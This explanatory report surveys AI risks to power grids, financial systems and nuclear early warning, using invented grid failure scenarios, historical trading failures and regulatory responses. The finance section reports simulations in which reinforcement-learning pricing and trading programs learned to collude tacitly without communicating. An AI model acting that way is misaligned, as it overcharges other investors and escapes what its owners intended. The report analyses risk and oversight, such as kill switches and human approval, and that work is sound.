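Forecasting is the most established use of AI in power grids. Operators need to predict tomorrow's demand, wind and sunshine to decide which power plants should be ready, and machine learning is good at making these predictions. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Scheduling software and staff both rely on forecasts, so a bad one can leave a grid short of power on a freezing morning, even though it doesn't directly switch anything on or off.

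A second use is to speed up a calculation called optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading any line or breaking any voltage limit. Solving it properly for a large grid is slow, so researchers train neural networks on thousands of solved cases to estimate new answers in milliseconds. This shortcut suits planning because engineers can check the result, and months may pass between a study and any physical change to the grid. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new connections, according to Rod Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026).

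Reinforcement learning is further from use in real control rooms. RTE, the French grid operator, has run a series of competitions called *Learning to Run a Power Network*, in which software agents keep a simulated grid running by switching lines and rearranging connections inside substations. Switching costs almost nothing compared with paying power plants to change their output, but there are far too many possible combinations for a person to try. In the United States, the national laboratory PNNL has worked on HADREC, which applies deep reinforcement learning to emergency control.

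Language models serve only as assistants on the grid, if they are used at all. NREL, another US laboratory, has developed one called eGridGPT for control rooms. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US energy department funding for AI tools that would support operators in real time and help manage grid operations.

In control rooms, then, a model normally advises a human operator instead of controlling the grid directly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as decision support that gives operators faster insights and recommendations. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, was similarly cautious about its own trials and expected AI to take time to reach its potential.

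AI could act alone much sooner in relays and in people's homes. IEEE PES PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, by an engineers' committee on relays, covers neural networks that look for high-impedance faults, such as a fallen wire that draws too little current for an ordinary relay to detect. If a relay acts on such a network's output, nobody has time to approve the decision. In homes, companies already use software to switch batteries and car chargers automatically in response to prices, without asking any grid control room. Each device is tiny, which is why regulators have given them less attention than power plants.

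Human approval is also a weaker safeguard if nobody can check the AI's advice. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and found a risk in "growing dependency".

The next four scenarios are invented. Each starts with a plausible AI error and asks which existing protection would stop it.

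### An alarm filter hides the decisive alarm

A storm sets off 3,000 alarms in an hour, far more than the control room operators can read. A filter trained on the alarms operators acted on in the past shows them the 60 it ranks highest. One line has disconnected and reconnected itself dozens of times over the years without consequence, so the filter ranks its alarm near the bottom. This time the line stays disconnected, and the operators don't see the alarm.

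The relays would still isolate any fault, and the grid should survive the loss of one line. The main protection against further failures is contingency analysis, software that uses live measurements to simulate the loss of each piece of equipment in turn and check whether anything would overload. It doesn't depend on the alarms, so it should warn the operators that the grid can no longer withstand another loss. The regional coordinator runs its own version. North American standards now require operators to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes.

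Those standards also require a watchdog that alerts operators when their alarm software has stopped, a lesson from 2003. But the watchdog would not detect this failure, because the filter is still running and has only misjudged one alarm. Operators would have to see the warning from the contingency analysis and trust it over an alarm screen that showed no problem. If the utility also used the filter to rank those warnings, a single error could hide both the alarm and the warning.

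This scenario requires at least two failures on the same afternoon, so a large blackout by this route is unlikely on any given day. The risk is still realistic, because FirstEnergy and its regional coordinator both had failures on the same afternoon.

### A controller meets conditions outside its training

A utility lets a reinforcement learning controller switch lines without approval. Training rewarded it for preventing overloads and damping swings, and penalized it when any voltage passed the legal limit. One mild spring day, demand is low, solar output is high and swings appear. The controller reconnects lines and reduces exports, which worked thousands of times in simulation. The swings fade, and the voltage climbs to just below the limit.

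Spanish and French operators got a similar result in 2025 by following their protocol. A controller that learned to imitate good operators might well have done the same, and its score would have been excellent until 12:32.

A sensible utility would first run each proposed action through a conventional simulation and block any that broke a limit. This would stop many bad actions, including most of the strange ones that learned controllers sometimes produce, but not this one, because it breaks no limit. Relays would then disconnect the generators to protect them, which would extend the cascade, and load shedding could make the voltage problem worse. Effective protection would come from measures unrelated to AI, namely a wider gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators disconnect, along with generators that control voltage automatically.

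It would help if the controller could detect when it was likely to fail. The 2021 edition of RTE's competition required agents to alert a human operator when they predicted they would fail. Such alerts help with problems the agent can predict, but a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it was not trained on, and an alert 30 seconds before a collapse gives a person too little time to act. Mathematical proofs about a neural network's behaviour are similarly limited because they hold only for the range of conditions that engineers specify.

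Existing protections are weaker in this scenario than in the other three. The best defence now is that utilities mostly don't let such controllers run transmission grids, but that could change if the controllers keep performing well on ordinary days.

### An optimiser returns a dispatch the grid cannot carry

A neural network estimates the cheapest output for each generator every five minutes, and its estimates of line flows are off by about 1% on average. Errors this small can still overload lines very often, because the cheapest solution often loads one or two lines right up to their limits to bring cheap power to customers. If the errors are equally likely to go either way, roughly half of the network's answers will overload a line that should be exactly at its limit. The average error doesn't show how often this happens.

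Most of these violations would be harmless. An overload of 10 MW heats the line slowly, so operators would have many minutes to respond. Power plants adjust their output automatically all day, and this would also correct small mismatches between supply and demand. An ordinary power-flow calculation protects against larger errors. Checking whether a proposed dispatch obeys the physics is much quicker than finding the best dispatch, so the utility can test each answer and return to its conventional software if one fails.

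The risk grows if the utility also speeds up the checking with a second neural network. Utilities would be strongly tempted to do this, because a full N-1 check on a grid with 10,000 elements takes about 10,000 separate calculations for every dispatch. If both networks learned from the same solved cases, they could be wrong about the same unusual day, and the mistake would pass the check. As long as the check stays conventional, this scenario looks like the least dangerous of the four.

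### Half a million cars start charging at once

Software in 500,000 electric cars across continental Europe could start charging them within a few seconds of a midnight drop in the price of electricity. At 7 kilowatts each, the cars would add 3.5 gigawatts (GW) of demand. Grid operators there keep fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW of generation, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, and a sudden rise in demand unbalances the grid in the same way. This could happen without any charger malfunctioning or a single company controlling them all.

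Europe's grid can survive a sudden shortfall of more than 3 GW. On 8 January 2021, a fault split the continental grid in two and left the north-western part short of about 6 GW. The frequency there fell to about 49.74 Hz, well above the 49 Hz at which load shedding begins. Cutting off industrial customers in France and Italy, who had agreed to this in advance, helped limit the fall. So on a normal night, 500,000 chargers would probably cause an alarming dip in frequency but no blackout. They could do more damage if a large power plant had just failed and used up the reserves. Five million chargers would be much more dangerous, because they would add 35 GW, more than Spain and Portugal together lost in 2025.

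The cheapest protection is a random delay. Britain requires new home chargers to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they respond to such a signal. If 3.5 GW of demand is spread over ten minutes, it rises by about 6 MW per second, which power plants can follow fairly easily. The delay also weakens a feedback loop in which all the chargers start at once and raise the price, then all stop and lower it again.

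Half a million simple timers would cause the same problem without AI. But software that learns could make the problem harder to predict. If many companies train their programs on the same prices, the programs may buy electricity at the same times, and those times may change whenever someone retrains a model. Forecasters would find this pattern harder to learn than that of a timer that always starts at midnight.

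### Data centres that drop off the grid

AI's electricity use has already disturbed power grids. These events did not involve decisions by AI models. The data centres involved also handle ordinary internet traffic, but the growth of AI is making them larger.

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that diverts surges) failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*). The line's protection worked properly, but about 1,500 MW of data centres switched to their own backup power almost at once, which the grid's operators had not expected. According to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*, this was new to planners, who had long prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not of so much demand.

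The equipment inside the data centres also worked as designed. A damaged line often reconnects itself several times in case the fault has cleared, and each attempt causes a brief dip in voltage. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls the data centres' response a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. They tolerate one or two dips, but switch to backup power after the third in a short period. This is a sensible way to protect the servers in one building, but when dozens of neighbouring buildings follow similar rules, one broken line can disconnect them all from the grid.

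A similar event followed in February 2025, and a far larger one on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes the larger event. A wire pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made it overheat. The line disconnected and tried to reconnect, and 24 seconds after the first fault, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. The drop in power flow raised the voltage, and a second wave of 1,099 MW followed about a minute later. These figures are preliminary, and the two waves add up to slightly more than the stated total of about 3,800 MW. Demand in the local utility's area fell 22%, from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW.

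The second wave resembled the Spanish cascade, except that rising voltage disconnected customers rather than generators. In both cases, the disconnections raised the voltage further. Automatic equipment and operators stopped the Virginia cascade by bringing the voltage down. The frequency peaked at a modest 60.092 Hz, and the imbalance was back within limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned within half an hour, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

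A bigger event is possible. The separate peak demands of the two main data centre clusters in northern Virginia add up to more than 6,400 MW, and both clusters are growing. The effect of such an event would probably depend on the time of day as well as its size. At night, fewer power plants are running near the clusters, so less equipment may be available to absorb reactive power.

A second problem is that AI training can make a large site's demand swing sharply within seconds, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC, which writes reliability standards for North America, regards these fluctuations as a high-impact risk. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that such swings and sudden drops leave operators little or no time to respond.

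On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC had found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres, and the alert listed seven actions. For example, planners should obtain the settings that make each site disconnect, simulate many sites disconnecting at once, and install recorders to capture what happens during a fault. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, 12 days after the July event, but the actions are voluntary and carry no penalties.

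On 16 July 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards by the end of the year. The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals in November.

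NERC's first standards still lack the most important requirement, which is that data centres "ride through" brief voltage dips by staying connected until the fault clears. Wharton told PJM's members in August that the first phase would cover connection requirements and modelling data, and that minimum ride-through rules were expected in 2027. Wind and solar plants had the same problem years ago, when their electronics disconnected during minor disturbances, and PJM responded with voluntary guidelines in 2019. Thousands of megawatts of data centres are already connected in Virginia, although David Souder, PJM's head of system operations, said that requirements need to be in place before the sites connect.

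## Could trading and lending algorithms cause a financial crisis?

Trading software already buys and sells without anyone approving each order, and it has caused sudden crashes and nearly bankrupted a large company. A financial crisis is bigger, because banks and other lenders lose so much that they stop lending or cannot pay their debts, and sound businesses then lay off staff. Algorithms probably couldn't cause a crisis alone in 2026, but they could turn an ordinary fall in prices into one if they made many firms sell the same assets faster than buyers or central banks could respond.

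### How selling forces more selling

An asset is liquid if its owner can sell a lot of it quickly without pushing the price down much. Leverage is the ratio of what a fund owns to its equity, the part it paid for with its own money. When the assets behind a loan lose value, the lender can make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. A fund that doesn't have the cash must sell assets.

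A hypothetical fund has assets of 100, debts of 90 and equity of 10, and its lenders allow leverage of no more than ten. If prices fall by 1%, the assets are worth 99 and the debt is still 90, so equity is 9 and leverage is 11. To get back to ten, the fund can hold only 90 in assets, so it has to sell 9. If the limit were five and the fund had started with equity of 20, the same fall would have forced it to sell only 4.

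The sale then pushes the price down again, and what happens next depends on how far it falls. In the table, selling 9 lowers the price by 0.5% in a liquid market and 1.5% in a thin one, and other sales move it in proportion.

| Round | Liquid market: forced sale | Equity left | Thin market: forced sale | Equity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
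| 3 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 13.9 | 6.1 |

In the liquid market, the spiral fades and the price settles a little under 2% lower. In the thin market, the second and third sales are both bigger than the first, and the price keeps falling until an outsider buys. Software can make a liquid market behave more like the thin one by making more funds sell the same asset or by making buyers withdraw. It can also shorten each round from days to seconds.

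Funds with this much debt are common. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds borrowing heavily to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds. Selling by funds that were cutting their debts seems to have helped push up French borrowing costs this year, but it had little effect on other markets.

### The flash crash of May 2010

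On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written jointly by staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The crash involved a lot of automation but, as far as investigators found, no machine learning.

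At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The group set its algorithm to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the passage that TraderPlanet reproduces. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas earlier that year the same group had spread a sale of this size over more than five hours.

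The rule treated trading volume as a proxy for liquidity because a busy market can usually absorb more selling, but panic can also raise volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the algorithm would sell about 900 in the next, and if panic raised the volume to 50,000, it would sell about 4,500.

High-frequency traders, whose computers often hold a position for only seconds or minutes, first bought many of the contracts, then started selling them. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that their trading raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. The futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, so stock prices fell too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes the "hot potato" trading that followed, in which fast traders passed the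 same contracts back and forth. They traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers came back and the price began to rise. Individual shares took longer to stabilize because many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far. With few real buyers or sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

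The fund group's share of the blame is disputed. The exchange pointed out that the algorithm did more than half of its selling after prices had started to rise, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same futures. But the feedback between volume and selling doesn't depend on who started the fall.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of old code on one server. Machine learning played no part in this failure either. Knight had installed new order-routing software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that, on the eighth server, switched on a function Knight had abandoned years before. That function didn't detect when a customer's trade was complete, so it kept sending orders.

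According to the SEC's order against Knight, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The company lost roughly $10 million a minute. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight had not connected its risk-monitoring tool to the order system, so passing a loss limit did not stop the orders. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software, which they suspected, from the seven healthy servers. Going back to the previous version is the usual response to a failed update, but here the previous version contained the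 fault, so the abandoned function started on those servers too.

Some share prices swung that morning, but the wider market barely moved, and investors rescued Knight within days. A firm's software can destroy it very quickly, but a financial crisis requires many firms to be wrong at the same time.

### Traders that learn the same thing

The 2010 algorithm and Knight's router followed fixed rules that someone could have read in advance. A learning system derives its rules from past data or trial and error, so its owners may not know what it will do in an unusual market, and they are even less likely to know what other firms' systems will do.

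Markets can produce sensible prices even when traders are fairly unskilled, but only if their mistakes are independent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how trading works, warns that agents trained on similar data or running the same model may share their errors. Suppose 100 funds each have a 5% chance of selling by mistake each day. If the mistakes are independent, about five funds sell on an average day, and the chance that 20 or more sell is about one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model and share its errors, they all sell on about one day in 20. Each fund's error rate is the same in both cases, so a fund that tested only its own system would see no difference.

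In August 2007, several hedge funds using similar statistical strategies, without modern AI, sold the same shares over about three days and lost heavily.

Trading programs that learn can also come to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple reinforcement-learning programs, each setting a price for its own product, learned to keep prices high without communicating. They typically captured 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji then ran a similar experiment in a simulated financial market. Several programs received private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how much to trade. The simulation also included traders who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and a market maker who set the price after seeing the total orders.

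A program that trades heavily on good information moves the price and gives the information away. If all the programs trade less than they competitively would, they all earn more. According to the same review, the programs learned to do this in two ways:

- Punishment: if one program trades too heavily, the price moves, and the others respond by trading heavily themselves, which removes its profit. This works only when prices are not too efficient and the programs' informational advantage is not too large.
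- Shared bad lessons: a program tries a heavy trade, loses money through bad luck and avoids heavy trades from then on, so it never finds out that they usually pay. Programs that learn in the same way acquire the same bias. The review calls this "artificial stupidity", and it persists even in efficient markets.

Collusion of this kind usually overcharges other investors, and it does not cause a crash. But it makes prices less informative and markets less liquid, so a forced sale would move the price further. The second mechanism also seems harder to police, because the programs are not responding to each other. The result comes from a simulation in which a few programs had a very long time to learn, and real markets change much faster.

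### Do language models follow the herd?

In February 2025, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and increase volatility (Treasury & Risk, *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets*, 2025). Two Federal Reserve economists tested the idea and mostly found the opposite.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models the investment decisions from classic experiments on herding. In a typical version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and the traders act in turn, seeing what earlier traders did. Suppose the first two buy, and the third gets a hint that the asset is worth 0. Taken together, the three traders' hints make the asset worth 70 on average. If the price were still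 50, the third trader should ignore the hint and buy. If the price has risen to about 84 to reflect the first two purchases, the third trader should sell, but people often copy the earlier traders anyway.

The models relied mainly on their private information and made more rational decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. However, explicitly guiding the models to maximise profit could lead them to herd when herding was profitable. The models had also picked up some human biases.

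A second experiment had similar results. Henning, Camerer and colleagues (2025) had language models trade an asset of known value in a type of laboratory market where people reliably produce bubbles and crashes. The models kept the price near the asset's true value, and their strategies varied less than people's.

These reassuring results don't address that lack of variety. Herding means copying other traders, and an experiment that gives each trader a different hint is a good test of it. But on a real trading day, thousands of agents might read the same headline. If they run on one or two underlying models, they could all sell without copying each other, and the price would fall as it does when people panic. Nobody has yet measured this in a live market. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is studying it in simulated markets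 with AI portfolio managers, in a project called Logos that it runs with the Bank for International Settlements.

### Slow errors in lending, fast ones in deposits

Lending algorithms may be more dangerous than trading algorithms, although their failures are much less dramatic. A trading error shows up in seconds, but a lender that underestimates the risk of a loan may find out three years later, after making thousands more like it.

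Suppose a bank has lent 100 and has equity of 8. Its model, trained on data from a decade of steady growth, predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, but in a recession 10% do. If the bank recovers half of each bad loan, it loses 5 instead of the expected 1, which is more than half its equity. The problem would be local if only one bank were in this position, but if most banks used similar models, they would all have lent too much to the same kinds of borrower and would all cut lending at once. House prices would fall, more borrowers would default, and banks following their models would lend even less.

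The 2008 crisis grew out of a shared mistake. Banks and rating agencies relied on conventional statistical models that underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole United States. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) lists AI in lending and insurance decisions, along with AI in markets, among its main concerns, because a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. There is no evidence yet that this has happened with AI, but evidence would be hard to find before a downturn, because an overoptimistic model and an accurate one make similar predictions while the economy is doing well.

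AI agents could make deposits leave banks much faster. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day using phones and online banking, without AI agents, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, expects AI assistants to cause a different kind of run, by moving customers' money to accounts that pay more interest. US current accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3–5%, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. A customer with $10,000 in a current account therefore gives up roughly $320 to $490 a year, and an agent could move the money without being asked each time. If many customers used such agents, banks would lose the cheap deposits that they use to make loans.

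Charles Scharf, the head of Wells Fargo, called this fear completely overblown because customers can already switch online in minutes. Customers can switch that quickly, but most don't bother, and banks depend on that. An agent that compared rates every day would remove the delay in switching.

A run driven by fear is the more serious risk. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100 and could raise 20 in cash within a day. It could survive withdrawals of 10, but not withdrawals of 25 by customers whose AI assistants all read the same rumour and recommend leaving within the hour. Deposit insurance should weaken the motive to withdraw, although it did little for Silicon Valley Bank, where more than 90% of deposits were uninsured.

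For now, large US banks are limiting AI agents' access to customers' accounts. 财联社 reports that JPMorgan and Citi do not let outside agents into these accounts, and Bank of America's chief executive wants a person to authorise money leaving an account. The broker Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents, though it plans a channel that would let agents read balances but not transfer money. These are company policies, and competition for customers could change them.

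### What AI agents do alone in late 2026

The best figures on autonomy come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that completed the survey in full.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
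|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where certain actions need approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row is about two firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even within the next year. Most agents help with office work and coding.

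Large firms elsewhere are also cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report summarised in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while, though they have an interest in believing this. US banks are deploying agents in trading and treasury departments, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026), but these agents do not necessarily have permission to trade.

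These figures understate how much software trades alone because they cover only agents, most of them built on language models. Older algorithms, some of which use machine learning, have placed orders without human approval for years, within limits that a person sets. The survey also counts firms rather than money, so two firms with very autonomous agents could be small start-ups or could handle a large share of a market.

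### How worried are central banks?

Through 2026, the Bank of England has held that the danger is small now but could grow quickly. In April, it told Parliament in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that would threaten the whole system. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank also rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and pointed to its simulations and scenario analysis. In November, its financial stability committee still considered the use of AI agents in important financial functions limited, but warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended.

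The survey supports the first half of that position, but the second half is a forecast, and nobody has much evidence for how fast firms will hand over control. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has gone further than his colleagues' joint statements. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The simulations support the warning about collusion. The other two are plausible but rest more on analogy with cases like the events of 2010.

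The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas most actively managed share funds took more than a year. It also found signs that the AI funds traded even more during the panic of March 2020. That is roughly what herding would look like, but the funds were few and small, and a fund that trades more in a panic might be buying. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, identified similar trades by similar models as one of several AI risks, along with dependence on the same few suppliers. It has since produced 12 practices for firms adopting AI, on matters such as testing and incident management. Good practice at each firm would have helped Knight, but it would do less to reduce the risk from 100 well-run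 firms that all use the same model.

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann make the strongest case for alarm in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024). In their view, a bank in trouble must choose whether to hold its assets or sell before others do, and the right choice depends on what the others will do. AI can work that out much faster than people can. If it predicts that the others will hold, it holds too, and the market may be calmer than it would have been with human traders. If it predicts that they will sell, it sells immediately, and a crisis that once took days or weeks could be over in hours. So AI might make small shocks milder and large ones worse. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the laboratory results, in which models traded more calmly than people until profit depended on following the crowd. It also implies that regulators could learn very little about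 the risk of a severe crisis from a run of quiet years.

### Why prices might not bounce back

People who doubt that trading algorithms could cause a financial crisis usually point out that flash crashes reverse within minutes. In the 2010 flash crash, prices recovered within about half an hour, and few people outside finance lost anything. Prices recover because other investors notice that shares are suddenly cheap for no reason and buy them.

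Investors who buy after a sudden fall can help prices recover when the cause is obviously a technical fault. This works badly when there is also real bad news, because nobody knows how much of the fall is justified, and prices may keep falling for weeks after an investor buys. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Part of the selling came from "portfolio insurance", a strategy in which funds used computer models to sell more futures as prices fell. The index took nearly two years to recover.

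British pension funds went through a clearer case of the leverage spiral in September 2022, again without AI. Government bond prices fell sharply after an unpopular budget, and funds that had borrowed against their bonds received margin calls. They sold bonds to raise cash, which lowered prices further and led to more margin calls. The fall stopped only after the Bank of England stepped in, eventually buying £19.3 billion of bonds.

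Lenders, and the clearing houses that guarantee trades between buyers and sellers, usually calculate margin calls once or a few times a day. The 2010 crash began and ended between lunch and the close of trading, so most of those calculations didn't use its prices. If it had begun ten minutes before the close, that evening's margin calls could have been based on its worst prices. Flash crashes are therefore good evidence that markets survive brief errors on fairly normal days, but weak evidence that they would survive one when many funds are already short of cash.

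### Trading halts and kill switches

A trading halt gives people time to check whether a price makes sense. The Chicago exchange's five-second pause in 2010 started automatically after the gap between buying and selling prices widened (IFM, 2011). The mechanism is designed to stop a chain of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order.

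US exchanges now also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays outside a permitted band. The whole stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. Market-wide halts happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time.

Trading halts can backfire. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them within a week, because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, and traders struggled to price funds whose contents they could not trade. Halts also don't cover most bonds and currencies, which trade directly between firms rather than on an exchange that could stop them. A fund that owes cash by the evening must still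 pay it during a halt, and may sell other assets to raise the money.

A kill switch cancels one firm's or one algorithm's orders and blocks new ones. It would have saved Knight most of the money it lost if someone had connected it to the loss limit. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is exploring such switches for AI trading. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, doubts that a person can realistically supervise every action an AI agent takes (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*), so an automatic stop makes sense.

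A switch that shuts down trading algorithms would also stop some that are buying. Much of the damage to individual shares in 2010 came after trading firms' own systems shut down as designed and left almost nobody to trade with. If the switches at 50 firms all respond to the same fall in price, they could remove many traders from the market at the worst moment. Each firm would also be left holding whatever it held when its trading stopped. A switch that responds to the firm's own behaviour, such as sending 1,000 times its usual number of orders, is much less likely to go off at every firm at once.

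### From a market fall to lost jobs

For a fall in prices to reach people who own no shares, several more protections would have to fail:

1. Prices would have to stay low until margin calls came due, despite halts and bargain hunters.
2. The losses would have to fall on firms with large debts. US share prices roughly halved between 2000 and 2002, but borrowed money had paid for relatively few of the shares, and the recession was mild. The mortgage losses of 2007 and 2008 were in heavily indebted banks.
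3. Those losses would have to exceed the collateral and capital that banks and clearing houses hold against them.
4. Central banks would have to lend too late, or to the wrong firms.

The damage would then spread as it does in other financial crises. Banks short of money refuse to renew loans, and a profitable company that borrows to cover wages until its customers pay can run out of cash in a month. If a major bank or clearing house failed, other firms' payments could stop the same day.

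The third protection is much stronger than it was in 2008, because regulators have made banks hold more capital. The 1987 crash did not cause a recession, largely because the fourth protection worked. The morning after the crash, the Federal Reserve promised to supply cash, and banks kept lending to brokers.

AI puts most strain on the fourth, because central banks still work at human speed. In 2022, the Bank of England began buying bonds three working days after the budget, which was fast by its usual standards. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest emergency lending that starts automatically when markets meet preset conditions. That would solve the speed problem, but traders' software would probably identify those conditions, and funds that expected a rescue might borrow more.

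## Could AI in nuclear early warning start a war by mistake?

A leader who receives a warning of nuclear attack may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to believe it. As far as the public record shows, no country lets AI order a nuclear launch, so an AI error would have to start a war by convincing people that an attack was real. People caught the best-known false alarms, usually by checking them against a source that did not share the fault. AI could make false alarms rarer, but it could also introduce the same error into several sources, so officers could not catch it by comparing them.

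### From a heat signal to a launch order

The US warning system is the best documented. Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust about a minute after launch. Computers on the ground compare the signal with those of known missiles and estimate where the missile is heading. Officers check that the sensors are working and tell senior commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. If the warning looks serious, commanders bring the president into a secure call and explain the options. Only the president can order a launch. Crews then check the order's codes and fire, and nobody can call the missiles back.

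A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The exact timetable is secret, but public estimates look roughly like this:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat |
| 2–5 | Officers assess the signal and report their confidence |
| 5–10 | Commanders confer and reach the president |
| 10–15 | Ground radars begin to pick up the missiles |
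| 10–20 | The president hears the options and decides |
| 20–25 | Crews receive the order, check it and launch |
| 30 | Warheads arrive |

The president would have perhaps five to ten of these minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which might leave no time for a decision.

The deadline is partly a choice. The United States keeps the option to fire its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, often called launch on warning. Analysts believe Russia has the same option, and the Pentagon says China is developing it. But most US missile submarines at sea would survive an attack, so a president could wait for the first explosions and still retaliate. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) urges countries to move away from launch on warning and give leaders more time to decide.

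US officers also check whether two sensors that work on different physical principles agree. Infrared satellites detect heat, and radars detect solid objects, so sunlight on a cloud might trigger a false alarm from a satellite but should not trigger one from a radar.

### Four false alarms without AI

None of these four false alarms involved AI.

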